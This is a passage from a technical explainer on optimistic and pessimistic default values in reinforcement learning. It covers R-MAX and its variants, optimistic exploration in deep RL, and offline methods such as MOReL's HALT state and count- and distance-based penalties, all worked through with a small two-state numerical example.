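| 11–13 | try, three times | back 16.2, try 20 |
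| 14 | back | try 8.1, back 9 |
| 15 onwards | stay | go 8.1, stay 10 |

By step 10 only "try" still has its default. The agent has taken "go" three times and earned nothing, but "go" is worth 18 in the model because it leads to "try". After "try" yields three zeros, its default is gone, the values of "go" and "back" fall too, and the agent returns to S and stays there. Counted from the first step, it collects 5.0 instead of the 10 it would have earned by never leaving S.

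### Why the detours must end

The proof uses two comparisons. First, the plan's value in the model is at least as high as the best policy's real value, because the model is accurate for known pairs and gives all others the maximum. Second, the plan does in reality what the model predicts unless it reaches an unknown pair. Over a run of T steps, Brafman and Tennenholtz bound the gap between the predicted and real average reward by the probability of reaching an unknown pair times the maximum reward.

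With a tolerance of 0.1 per step and a maximum reward of 2, a plan is within 0.1 of the best possible if its chance of reaching an unknown pair is below 0.1/2 = 5 percent. A plan worse than that has at least a 5 percent chance of producing a new record. The agent can follow the plan without knowing which case it is in.

The second case can't continue forever, since the agent needs only m records for each pair. In the run above, the agent made 4 × 3 = 12 visits to unknown pairs, and steps 10 and 14 were the only other steps before it settled. If each run has a 5 percent chance of reaching an unknown pair, 12 visits take at most 240 runs on average.

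The proof must also allow for errors in the known pairs, which makes m enormous. Brafman and Tennenholtz set it to at least (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states, R the maximum reward, ε the allowed error and T the number of steps the best policy needs to come close to its long-run average reward. With N = 2, T = 10, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, m is at least about 4.1 billion. In practice people tune m. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2006) reports the best results for R-MAX with m at 6 or 9 on a problem with seven states.

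For discounted rewards, theorists count the steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state. Strehl and colleagues give a bound that grows, apart from logarithms, as

(states² × actions) / (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁶)

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by a million. *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) reduced the bound's dependence on the number of states from quadratic to linear. The paper's algorithm keeps collecting fresh batches of m records after a pair is known, and it accepts a new batch only if that lowers the pair's value. Estimates can therefore only move down from the default. Each batch can be much smaller because it only has to estimate the next state's average value accurately, not every transition probability.

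### R-MAX on abstract states

Starre and colleagues apply the same procedure to an agent that sees only groups of states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the grouping as an input.

1. For every abstract state and action, set the probability of returning to the same abstract state to 1, set the reward to 1 and start an empty list.
2. Choose the threshold m.
3. As long as some list has fewer than m entries, compute the best plan for the next T steps from the current abstract state, and follow it for that long.
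4. At each step, if the list for the current pair has fewer than m entries, add the group that the action led to.
5. At the first entry, replace the reward of 1 with the observed reward.
6. At entry number m, replace the loop with the observed frequencies.
7. When every list is full, compute the best policy for the finished model and follow it from then on.

Taken literally, the fifth line can end the optimism too early. After one trial, "go" has its real reward of 0 but still loops back to S in the model, so it looks like a wasted step and the planner prefers "stay" the next time it plans from S. If the agent has taken only "back" in T by then, it never returns to test "try", even if "try" would give the maximum reward forever. The fictitious state in the original prevents this because it keeps giving the maximum reward after the first real reward is known. Rao and Whiteson's pseudocode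 prevents it by changing the reward and the transitions together at visit m. The loop and the fictitious state are interchangeable only while the loop gives the maximum reward.

The guarantee says that, with high probability, the agent soon earns at least

best return − 2ε − 3g, where g = Tη_R + (T(T − 1)/2) × η_T × (number of groups)

The similarity limits η_R and η_T are those of the previous section. More data can make ε arbitrarily small, but g depends only on the grouping and the horizon T. With ten groups, T = 10, η_R = 0.01 and η_T = 0.001, g is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, so the agent may lose 3g = 1.65 out of a possible 10 however long it learns. At T = 50, the same grouping gives 3g = 38.25 out of 50. In exchange, the number of steps needed depends on the number of groups instead of the number of original states. Samples from a group depend on each other, so grouping requires a larger m,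 which is already included in the number of steps.

Grouping also limits how much the high default makes the agent explore. Once the agent has recorded "try" m times in x, the model stops using the default for y as well, and the agent has no further reason to test the action in y.

### Using the first few records

R-MAX ignores a pair's records until there are m of them. Rao and Whiteson illustrate the waste with one state and two actions, one always paying 0 and the other always paying the maximum. Until one of them reaches m trials, R-MAX can't tell them apart and picks at random. Their algorithm, V-MAX, assumes the best only about trials that haven't happened yet. After n of m trials, a pair's value is

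(n/m) × (value estimated from the records) + (1 − n/m) × (maximum value)

In Rao and Whiteson's example, one trial of the bad action is enough to rule it out. The saving is much smaller in the two-state problem, where V-MAX stops choosing "try" after 93 zeros instead of 100 when m = 100 and the other pairs are known. The estimate for "try" includes the chance to try again from T, so optimism about future trials counts at every step of the loop. V-MAX has the same worst-case bound as R-MAX. In their tests on two tasks, it could do much better than R-MAX, and its results hardly changed when m was larger than necessary.

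Interval estimation uses the recorded data from the first trial onward and adds a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of trials and β is a constant. The bonus is undefined when n is 0, so an untried pair still needs a default. The method therefore starts every Q-value at the maximum. Suppose β is 2 and the other pairs have so much data that their bonuses are negligible. After n rewards of zero, repeating "try" is worth 10 × 2/√n. This is 10 after four trials and 8.9 after five, when the planner takes "back" instead.

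The proof requires a far larger β. With m = 100 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula in Strehl and colleagues gives a β of about 42 for this problem, and "try" would look attractive until the algorithm cuts off the bonus at m trials. People tune β by hand, as they do m.

Using early records doesn't always help. On random problems with 50 states, Strehl and colleagues found the curves for R-MAX and interval estimation so alike that they plotted only one. They also built a problem resembling a row of slot machines and counted the steps needed to collect a total reward of 15,000. The best policy needed 9,213 steps, and choosing at random took 90,252. When the models could hold only a few samples per pair, R-MAX needed 12,129 steps and interval estimation needed 12,914. With up to 100 samples per pair, interval estimation was faster, needing 10,135 steps while R-MAX needed 11,286.

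The same experiments suggest that full replanning is often unnecessary. With the larger models, a variant of R-MAX that makes one Bellman backup per step took 11,127 steps, about the same as R-MAX, but used 4,438 backups instead of 336,384.

### An optimistic planner for Pitfall! (2018)

These algorithms solve their whole model, which is impossible when there are too many states. In *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning*, Keramati, Whang and colleagues (2018) asked whether optimism still works when the planner can't search the whole model. They tested this on Pitfall!, an Atari game with 255 rooms, few rewards and many penalties. They report that no earlier method had scored above zero on it without human demonstrations.

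The program modelled objects instead of screen images. All objects of one type shared a table of counts, which predicted how an object would move from its size, its position and any object it was touching. The program picked the simplest set of features that made the predictions nearly deterministic. Each action included a fixed wait afterwards, which also made outcomes more predictable. If the planner looked up a combination that a table had no record of, the model returned a state with the maximum reward. A collision between types of object that had never touched before also earned the maximum. A tree search of limited depth then chose the action.

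In a two-room version of the game, the optimistic search needed 5.0 episodes on average to reach the reward consistently. Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and plans in it, needed 6.2, and a Bayesian planner needed 11.0. Keramati and colleagues attribute the difference to randomly drawn models being optimistic in some places and pessimistic in others, which means a short search may never reach the optimistic parts. A high default that applies everywhere also raises values near the root of the search tree.

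In the full game, more than 80 percent of runs earned a positive reward within 50 episodes, and the agent found 21 rooms on average. Its score still averaged −193.5 over all episodes, and the reported best-episode score was 606.6, with a very large spread. Human players scored between 3,662 and 47,821. The agent read the objects from the game's memory and was given the waits, so it had much more help than methods that learn from pixels. The result shows that optimistic defaults can drive exploration through a partial search if the model pools experience well.

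### Neural networks lose the high default

In a table, an unseen pair keeps its starting value until the agent tries it, but a neural network doesn't store a separate value for each pair. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* that the usual ways of initialising a network give Q-values near zero, which is the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. In that case, the default is pessimistic even though nobody chose it to be.

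Initializing a neural network to output high values doesn't guarantee that unseen state-action pairs will keep them. Rashid and colleagues set the final layer of ten networks to output about 3 everywhere, then trained them on a few data points. The outputs away from the data also changed, and they changed differently in each network. Training on known pairs changes weights that also produce the values of unknown pairs, so the optimism can vanish before it leads the agent to explore them.

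The bonuses that many deep-learning agents add to rewards don't reliably give unvisited pairs high values either. An agent collects a bonus only for pairs it has visited, and whether high values spread to unvisited pairs depends on how the network generalises. A bonus may even make the agent less likely to explore. Rashid and colleagues describe a single state where one action gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives 1, with both values starting at 0. If the agent happens to pick the first action, that action's value rises and the agent repeats it forever. A bonus for the visit raises the value further.

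Their remedy leaves the network alone and adds the optimism whenever the program reads a value:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

N is the number of visits to the pair, C sets the size of the bonus and M sets how fast it shrinks. With C = 1 and M = 2, the poor action's value after one trial is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, while the untried action's value is 1. The agent switches to the untried action, which is better, and stays with it.

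The program has to add the bonus both when it chooses an action and when it computes the value of a next state. Suppose the network returns 0 for "try" in the two-state problem and C is 20. If the program added the bonus only when choosing an action, the agent would pick "try" in T, but once it had learned the other values it would never leave S for T, because "go" would be worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the program also adds the bonus when computing next-state values, "go" is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. For a version with tables, Rashid and colleagues prove that the bonus keeps the efficiency guarantee of the optimistic algorithm they started from, provided M is at least 1. Their deep-learning version did better on hard exploration tasks than agents that only added a bonus to the reward.

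The method needs counts, but in large problems almost every state is new. Rashid and colleagues therefore count over compressed versions of the state, such as a shrunken image of the game screen. This groups states together, so a new state that falls into a well-visited group gets almost no bonus. A network can estimate the counts instead, but *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that such a network tends to give a bonus near 0 to states very unlike its training data, which should get the largest bonus. The fix is to add the output of a second, random network that training never changes, scaled so that a completely new state starts with an estimated count of about 1.

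### Unmapped ground

Robot navigation has a version of this default. A navigation program typically divides the ground into cells and gives each a cost of crossing, including cells the sensors haven't covered. A common choice, known as the freespace assumption, is to treat these unmapped cells as passable at the ordinary cost. Since the planner minimises cost, the lowest plausible cost is the optimistic default.

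Suppose a direct route has three mapped cells followed by three unmapped ones, and a fully mapped detour has 14 cells. If every cell costs 1, the direct route costs 6 and the robot takes it. If a wall blocks the first unmapped cell, the robot returns to the start and takes the detour, for a total cost of 3 + 3 + 14 = 20. It marks the cell as blocked and doesn't try it again. Each failed attempt adds at least one blocked cell to a finite map, so the number of failures is limited, for the same reason as in R-MAX. If each unmapped cell cost more than 3.67, the robot would take the detour immediately and never learn whether the direct route was open.

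Optimism requires less exploration here than in R-MAX. One look is usually enough to tell whether a wall is there, so m can be 1. The sensor can also correct the default before the robot enters the cell, though not when the hazard is a drop that the sensor can't see.

### When the correction never comes or comes too late

With a fixed dataset, the planner can't collect the data it needs to replace a default value. The R-MAX proof shows that a plan is either near-optimal or likely to reach an unknown state-action pair, but reaching one offline doesn't improve the model. A threshold of m records makes this problem worse because pairs with some records, but fewer than m, also keep the maximum value.

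The other half of the proof still holds offline. If an optimistic plan avoids all unknown pairs, the missing data could not reveal a much better plan. Suppose "stay" earned 1.9 instead of 1. Staying would be worth 19, while leaving and then choosing "try" would be worth at most 0.9 × 20 = 18. The planner would stay even with the highest possible default, so more data on "try" would not change its choice.

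Irreversible actions are a problem even when the agent can learn. To collect m records of "try", it has to be able to return to T. If the first trial wrecks the machine, the agent in the run above earns nothing beyond the 2.71 it has already earned. Small risks also add up over many untried actions. If each of 500 pairs has an independent 1 percent chance of causing permanent damage, an agent that tries them all has a 99.3 percent chance of causing such damage.

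The theorems still hold in such problems, but they guarantee very little. Brafman and Tennenholtz measure a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If one state is a wreck where the agent earns 0 forever, whatever it does, the guaranteed reward is 0. Strehl and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. Every policy is equally good in the wreck, so the agent counts as near-optimal from then on. Starre and colleagues assume that the agent can always get back to every state, which rules out the wreck.

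Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledged that an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell that an action is good until it has tried the alternatives, and that one of those may lead to a bad state it can't leave. They considered their results interesting mainly for problems in which every state can be reached from every other. In other problems, the agent needs outside information about which actions are safe to test, which is the subject of research on safe exploration.

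### Optimism within known limits

Outside information is often available and can lower the default without making it pessimistic. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models*, van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes (2025) assume that a given set of models contains the true one. For every state-action pair, they compute the highest and lowest Q-values that any model in the set allows. During exploration, the agent can then skip any action whose highest possible value is below another action's lowest possible value.

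Suppose an engineer knows that neither "try" nor anything it leads to can give a reward above 1 per step. The upper limit for "try" then falls from 20 to 10. Going to T to test it is worth at most 9, and staying in S guarantees 10, so the agent never explores "go". In T, the limit of 10 is still above the 9 that "back" guarantees, so an agent that ends up there may test "try".

Van Hulst and colleagues tried the method on two small simulated tasks. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice, they told the agent the rewards and which moves were impossible, but not the probabilities of the other moves. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they gave it the physics except for one mass. In both tasks, the method learned a good policy faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning with random exploration. The paper doesn't compare the method with R-MAX or interval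 estimation, so the tests don't show how much the known limits add to optimism alone.

A second version recalculates the limits during learning and pulls them towards the observed frequencies. It learned fastest in both tasks, but while data are scarce, its limits may no longer contain the true value. Known limits also don't stop the agent from testing a harmful action if they still allow a high value. If "try" could either give the maximum reward forever or wreck the machine, its limits are 0 and 20, and the agent still tests it. The convergence proofs assume that the agent visits every state infinitely often, for instance by restarting in different states, which it can't do after wrecking the machine.

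## Low default values that keep the planner within the data

An offline planner can't test an untried action, so many offline methods reverse R-MAX and give unknown pairs the worst value instead of the best. A plan then scores well in the model only if it stays among pairs with data. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method that works with a table or a neural network and with any planner.

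### A state called HALT

The recipe has four steps.

1. Learn the transitions from the dataset.
2. Mark each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if one can guarantee that its learned next-state probabilities are within α of the true ones in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.
3. Add an absorbing state called HALT, which pays −κ (minus kappa) at every step, and send every unknown pair there with certainty.
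4. Plan in the resulting model as usual.

The second step depends on what one can guarantee, so the model may be accurate for a pair that the detector marks as unknown. "Unknown" also differs from "unseen". A pair with two records may have too little data for a guarantee, and a network may predict well for an unseen pair that closely resembles recorded ones.

A detector that only counts records can fail when states are grouped. In the example with x and y, it would mark "try" as known for the whole group, so HALT would not be used. A guarantee would need the similarity limits described earlier.

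The paper gives two versions of when the penalty starts. In the formal definition, the unknown pair keeps its ordinary reward and HALT gives a reward of −κ from the next step onward. In the accompanying text and the proof, the unknown pair itself receives −κ instead of its ordinary reward. With γ = 0.9, κ = 2 and an ordinary reward of 0, the pair is worth −18 in the first version and −20 in the second. The first version requires a reward for a pair without data, which is available because Kidambi and colleagues assume a known reward function. In their experiments, the program instead ended the simulated run at the unknown pair and applied one large penalty. The same κ can therefore have different effects in different implementations, so it helps to check which version each uses before copying a value.

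### What the pessimistic model guarantees

Let J(π) be the real value of a policy π and J_p(π) its value in the model with HALT. Rewards lie between −R and R, and κ equals R. Kidambi and colleagues prove that

J(π) − A − B − (2R/(1 − γ)) × E[γ^T] ≤ J_p(π) ≤ J(π) + A + B

- A is the error from estimating where runs start. It equals 2R/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the real and estimated starting distributions.
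- B is the error from the known pairs, 2γRα/(1 − γ)².
- T is the number of steps before π first takes an unknown pair in the real problem. E[γ^T] is the average of γ^T, which counts as 0 for runs that never reach an unknown pair.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, values range from −10 to 10. B is 1.8 when α is 0.01, but 18 when α is 0.1, nearly the full width of that range. So the bound is useful only if the detector is strict. Both A and B shrink as the amount of data grows.

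The term with T appears only on the left because the model's reward for an unknown pair, −R, is never higher than the real one. Ignoring estimation errors, the same policy produces matching runs in the real problem and in the model until it takes an unknown pair. From then on, the model gives a reward of −R at every step, for a total of −R/(1 − γ), while the total in the real problem is at most R/(1 − γ). The difference is at most 2R/(1 − γ), and it is multiplied by γ^T because it starts T steps in the future. This protects against model exploitation, because the model can underestimate a policy's value by a lot but can overestimate it only through estimation error.

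The two inequalities imply that a policy chosen by planning in this model loses at most 2A + 2B compared with the best policy, plus any planner error, plus the term with T calculated for the best policy. With enough data only the last term remains, so the bound depends on how soon the best policy would leave the known pairs. If it leaves immediately, the bound is 20. If it leaves after 10 steps, the bound is 20 × 0.9¹⁰ = 7.0, and after 50 steps it is 0.10. If it has a 5 percent chance of leaving after 10 steps and otherwise never leaves, the bound is 0.35.

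A bound based on the share of visits to unknown pairs is much looser than one based on the time of the first visit. Suppose the best policy reaches an unknown pair after 10 steps and visits only unknown pairs from then on. Its discounted share of visits to them is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Kidambi and colleagues also state their bound in terms of this share, which gives 2R/(1 − γ)² × 0.35, or about 70, although no policy can lose more than 20. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, criticise MOReL's theorem for this kind of excess. Their criticism applies to the version with visits but not to the term with T, since γ^T is never more than 1.

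Given enough data, every state-action pair taken by the policy that collected the data becomes known, so T is infinite for that policy and the last term disappears. The new plan is then at least as good as that policy, apart from estimation and planning errors, even if the best policy lies far outside the data.

In the worst case, no default value can avoid the remaining loss. Kidambi and colleagues construct a corridor of states with three actions in each, where only one action leads forward and only the far end gives a reward. The data include the correct action in the first state and at the end, but not in between. Whatever value a method gives the missing pairs, it has to guess a long sequence of actions, and the expected time to get through grows exponentially with the corridor's length. For small amounts of missing coverage, the lower bound on the loss from this example matches their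 upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

### The 2020 experiments

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated walking and running robots, with five datasets of a million steps for each. MOReL had the best average score on 12 of the 20 datasets, and the next-best method led on 5. MOReL led on all ten datasets for the hopper and the ant, two of the five for the walker, and none for the half-cheetah. The scores for the other methods came from an earlier paper rather than side-by-side runs, and the comparison leaves out everything published since 2020.

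The comparison with planning without pessimism is more relevant to defaults, because the two planners differ only in how they treat unknown pairs. The planner without pessimism often did about as well as earlier offline methods at first. But after a few hundred rounds of improving its policy in the model, its actual performance could fall sharply on three of the four robots, while MOReL's kept rising or held steady.

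A smaller test on the hopper varied how much of the model counted as known. The detector marked a state-action pair as unknown when the predictions of four networks disagreed by more than a limit. The table gives this limit as a multiple of the largest disagreement on the recorded data.

| Limit on disagreement | Value in the model | Value in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
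| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No limit | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With strict limits, the model underestimated the policy's real score, as the theorem allows. With a very loose limit or none, it overestimated the score. A limit in the middle gave the best real score. Kidambi and colleagues write that strict limits gave poor results partly because they made the search harder. When simulated runs keep ending abruptly, the planner has trouble improving its policy. The theorem doesn't cover this drawback of pessimism because it assumes a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy in any model.

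Pessimism also didn't make up for poor data. When the dataset came from a random policy instead of a partly trained one, the ant's score dropped from 3,663 to 1,001 and the hopper's from 3,642 to 2,354.

### A default that follows from the counts

HALT divides pairs into two classes. Another family of methods lowers every estimate by a penalty that depends on the number of records, so a pair becomes more attractive gradually as its data accumulate. (Other graded penalties use distance from the data or model disagreement. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020), in *Offline Learning for Planning*, contrast one of these with MOReL.)

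The simpler of Yin and Wang's two algorithms applies to episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed H. At every backup, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the usual Q-value from the recorded averages.
2. Subtract a penalty proportional to H/√n, where n is the number of records for the pair. If n is 0, use a penalty of the order of H.
3. Replace a negative result with 0, and cap the result at the largest total still obtainable.

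In the two-state problem the largest value is 20, so a penalty of this kind is 20/√n, leaving out the constants and logarithms that the proofs require. Suppose every record of "try" shows a reward of 2 and a return to T, and the other pairs have so much data that their penalties are negligible. After one record, the Q-value of "try" is 2 + 0.9 × 9 − 20 = −9.9, which is raised to 0. The planner prefers "try" to "back" in T only once the penalty falls below 1.1, which takes 331 records. It takes 507 records before the planner leaves S to reach "try".

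An unseen pair (n = 0) needs no separate default, because the penalty lowers its value to 0, as in the offline algorithm of Chi and colleagues. The same rule covers pairs with one record or fifty, with a larger penalty for pairs with fewer records. Unlike R-MAX, the planner uses all the records from the start.

The cutoff has to be the lowest possible value, which is 0 only because the rewards can't be negative. With rewards from −1 to 1 and γ = 0.9, it would be −10.

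A penalty of 20/√n is also wasteful when the outcomes hardly vary. Yin and Wang's main algorithm uses the spread in the data instead, with a penalty of the order of

√(variance/n) + H/n

where the variance is that of the reward plus the value of the next state. If "try" always gives the same reward and always returns to T, the variance is 0 and the penalty is 20/n in the example. The planner in T then needs only 19 records, and the planner in S needs 23. The method that Chi and colleagues describe for discounted problems uses the same kind of penalty. Their formula includes a constant, for which they give 144 as an example, and with the logarithm this makes the penalty several thousand times larger than 20/n. The proofs therefore show how the penalty should shrink with n, but they don't give a size that anyone would want to use on a small dataset.

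### Coverage of one good policy

Pessimism reduces the amount of data a planner needs. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why with a one-step choice between several actions. For each action, the data give an estimate and a lower confidence bound, a number that the true value very probably exceeds. The planner picks the action with the highest lower bound. Call the best action a* and the chosen one c. Then

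value of a* − value of c ≤ value of a* − lower bound of c ≤ value of a* − lower bound of a*

The first inequality holds because c's true value is at least its lower bound, and the second because c has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. This limit doesn't depend on how uncertain the other actions' values are.

Using lower bounds solves the earlier problem of five untried actions in T with estimates of either 13 or −3. If the planner is given an error bound of 8 for these estimates, the lower bounds are 5 and −11. Both are below 9, the value of "back", so the planner takes "back" however many untried actions there are.

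In problems with many steps, the argument applies to whole policies. A planner that uses plain estimates may choose any policy whose value it overestimates, so it needs data covering every policy it might choose. Such coverage can be impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With five actions and ten steps, the tree has 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) paths, so however the data are spread, some path gets at most one record in 9.8 million.

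A pessimistic planner needs coverage of only one good policy. Chi and colleagues measure it by C*, the best policy's concentrability coefficient, or largest ratio of visits to data. For a loss of at most ε, the required number of records grows, apart from logarithms, as

S × C* / ((1 − γ)³ × ε²)

where S is the number of states. They also give a lower bound of the same order, so no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The number of actions doesn't appear. If an operator already follows a nearly optimal policy, C* is close to 1, and it doesn't matter that most of the table is empty. The transition table itself has S² entries for each action, and the number of records can be far smaller than that. The planner can find a good plan with a model that is wrong almost everywhere, provided that it's right where the good policy goes.

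Yin and Wang make the accounting more precise. In their bound, each pair that the best policy visits adds approximately

(the policy's chance of taking the pair at that step) × √(variance / expected number of records)

to the loss. Suppose the best policy takes a pair with probability 0.1 and the policy that collected the data takes it with probability 0.01. In 10,000 episodes, the pair gets about 100 records. If the standard deviation is 2, it adds 0.1 × 2/√100 = 0.02, before constants. Pairs that the best policy never takes add nothing to this main term. C* reduces all this to the single worst ratio, so it can make a dataset look much poorer than it is when only one rare pair has little data.

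Jiang and Xie point out that the same argument applies to any policy the data cover, not only the best one, so a pessimistic planner can compete with the best covered policy. In an abstract model, however, the data can cover the groups but miss some of the original states, and the guarantees then apply to the abstract problem rather than the original one.

### When the data miss part of every best policy

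If the best policy uses a state-action pair that is missing from the data, C* is infinite and the sample-size formula doesn't help. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, and advises against deploying a new policy when coverage is poor. Yin and Wang ask the narrower question of how much the planner loses in this case.

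They add one absorbing state that pays 0. Every never-sampled pair gets a reward of 0 and leads there with certainty, and all other pairs keep their estimates and penalties. The missing pairs no longer need a penalty, because the model now contains a definite (and pessimistic) outcome for each of them. The loss against the best policy is then at most the sum of

- the expected number of steps that the best policy would spend in the extra state
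- the same estimation errors as before, now only for pairs the policy reaches before leaving the data

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and the best policy has a 10 percent chance of taking its first missing pair at step 11 and otherwise takes none. With probability 0.1 it loses the rewards of steps 11 to 20, so the first part of the bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1, out of a possible 20. If the best policy always takes a missing pair at step 1, the first part is 20 and the bound gives no guarantee. If the data cover the best policy, the first part is 0 and the bound reduces to the earlier one.

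This is the same quantity as the term with T in MOReL's theorem, with a fixed number of steps in place of discounting. Both measure how much of the task remains when the best policy first leaves the data. MOReL's version has a factor of 2R because its rewards range from −R to R, while here each lost step reduces the total reward by at most 1.

The theorem makes no assumption about coverage, but it requires a minimum amount of data. The number of episodes must be large compared with 1/p, where p is the smallest nonzero probability with which the data-collecting policy takes any state-action pair at a given step. If an operator takes some action once in 10,000 episodes, the theorem requires well over 10,000 episodes. With fewer, pairs can be missing by chance, and the planner avoids them just as it avoids pairs that the operator never takes.

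### How large the penalty should be

Once κ is large enough to make the planner avoid unknown pairs, its exact size matters only for known actions that occasionally lead to them.

Suppose a known action earns 1 per step, but each step has a 1 percent chance of entering a group with no data on any action. Let d be the default value of that group. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value Q of repeating the action satisfies Q = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99Q + 0.01d), which gives

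Q = (1 + 0.009d) / 0.109 = 9.17 + 0.0826d

The factor 0.0826 is E[γ^T] for this policy, the same discounted time that appears in MOReL's theorem. Any change in the default changes the value of the known action by 0.0826 times as much. The next table repeats the calculation for other risks, and its last column shows how low the default must be before the planner prefers a risk-free alternative worth 5.

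| Chance per step of entering the group | Value at d = 0 | Value at d = −20 | Value at d = −1,000 | Alternative wins when d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.91 | 9.73 | 0.99 | −550.6 |
| 1% | 9.17 | 7.52 | −73.4 | −50.6 |
| 10% | 5.26 | −4.21 | −468 | −0.6 |

If HALT gives a reward of −κ at every step from the unknown pair onward, d equals −10κ. At a risk of 1 percent, the planner switches to the alternative when κ exceeds about 5.06, roughly five times the action's reward per step.

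Whether the switch is sensible depends on how low the group's true value could be. If rewards can't be negative, the group is worth at least 0 and the known action at least 9.17. A planner with d = −1,000 takes the alternative worth 5 and so loses at least 4.17, whatever the group contains. Because 0 is already the worst case, the larger penalty adds no protection and only distorts the choice among known actions. If rewards can be as low as −1, the worst case is −10 and the known action is worth at least 8.35, so it is still the better choice.

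The lowest possible reward is therefore a natural setting for −κ, and MOReL's theorem uses it. A still lower value makes sense if the reward omits some kind of damage, though a separate safety penalty would express that more directly. Someone who thinks the worst case is unlikely may find even the lowest possible reward too cautious, and could instead plan with a range of values or a probability distribution.

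A very large penalty also makes the plan depend on a few records. An estimated risk of 1 percent may come from a single record in 100. Suppose two actions both earn 1 per step and both have a true risk of 1 percent. Each has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing no such record in 100 trials. If the first action produces one and the second produces none, their values at d = −1,000 are −73.4 and 10, even though they are equally risky. At d = 0 the values are 9.17 and 10, and a slightly higher reward for the first action could outweigh the sampling difference.

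The right κ for one grouping can be wrong for another. If 1,000 transitions are distributed uniformly at random over 100 groups, practically every group has some data. With 1,000 groups, about 37 percent have none. Known actions then lead to unknown groups much more often, so a penalty that hardly affected the plan with 100 groups can determine most of it with 1,000.

Kidambi and colleagues set the penalty below the lowest reward in the dataset by an amount chosen from 30, 50, 100 and 200. They used 50 for the hopper and 100 for the ant. Some margin is reasonable because the lowest recorded reward may be higher than the lowest possible one. But they found that its size made little difference in these tasks, as long as the penalty wasn't positive. The hopper test with different disagreement limits used a penalty of 0 and simply ended the run. Its best score of 3,596 is within the range of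 3,535 to 3,724 from the main tests.

This is probably because the robots earn positive rewards mainly for moving forward, so ending a run early already forfeits everything they could have earned later. In a task where most steps have negative rewards, the planner would seek out unknown state-action pairs, because ending the run at a penalty of 0 would avoid further losses. Kidambi and colleagues leave open how much the penalty's size matters outside the tasks they tested.

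## Penalties that grow with distance from the data or with model disagreement

A penalty based on counts is of little use when a state consists of several measurements, such as the angle and speed of a pole, because almost every pair the planner considers has a count of zero and gets the full penalty. Grouping states raises the counts but treats all states in a group alike. Another approach is to use an estimate from the most similar recorded pairs and subtract an amount that grows with their difference from the pair being considered.

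### Borrowing from the nearest records

Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, built an offline planner on this idea. It works in five steps.

1. Encode every state as a list of numbers, so that any two states have a distance. The numbers can be raw measurements or the output of a neural network's inner layer.
2. For a state s and an action a, find the k recorded uses of a that started nearest to s.
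3. Average their rewards, after subtracting C times the distance from each.
4. Give each of the k recorded next states a probability of 1/k.
5. Solve the resulting table with repeated Bellman backups.

Let record i have reward r_i and next state s_i′, and let d_i be the distance from s to the state where that record started. Then

model reward of (s, a) = (1/k) × the sum of (r_i − C × d_i)

The table is finite even though the states are continuous, because every move in the model ends in a next state from the data. Only those states need rows. For any other state, the program looks one step ahead into the solved table:

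Q(s, a) = (1/k) × the sum of (r_i + γ × the best Q-value at s_i′ − C × d_i)

The method needs no separate rule for an unseen pair if the data include the same action in another state. It treats different actions as infinitely far apart, so it can't use records of one action to estimate another, and an action that never appears in the data still needs a default value. Shrestha and colleagues note that earlier work on exploration used a similar model but gave distant pairs a bonus instead of a penalty.

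Suppose the log for the two-state problem also contains one use of "try" in a third state, Z, at distance 0.5 from T. The agent earned 2 and stayed in Z, so repeating "try" there forever is worth 20. With k = 1, "try" in T is worth 20 − 0.5C. The penalty applies only once because the planner expects "try" to lead to Z, where the record is at distance zero. The planner leaves S if "try" in T is worth more than 11.11, so C must exceed 17.8 to keep it in S. C must exceed 22 for the planner to choose "back" in T as well.

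Shrestha and colleagues suggest setting C to the order of magnitude of the observed rewards. Here that is 1 or 2, so "try" is still worth at least 19 and the planner goes to T. The rule fails because the penalty applies only once, while the planner receives the borrowed reward forever. If the record had led back to T, the penalty would apply at every step, and "try" would be worth (2 − 0.5C)/(1 − 0.9) = 20 − 5C. A C of 1.78 would then be enough to keep the planner from going to T. The rule therefore suits plans that stay far from the data for many steps, but its penalty is too weak for a single jump into a state that appears very valuable.

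C also depends on the scale of the encoding. Multiplying all the encoded numbers by ten would raise the distance to Z to 5 and lower the threshold for C from 17.8 to 1.78, without changing the problem.

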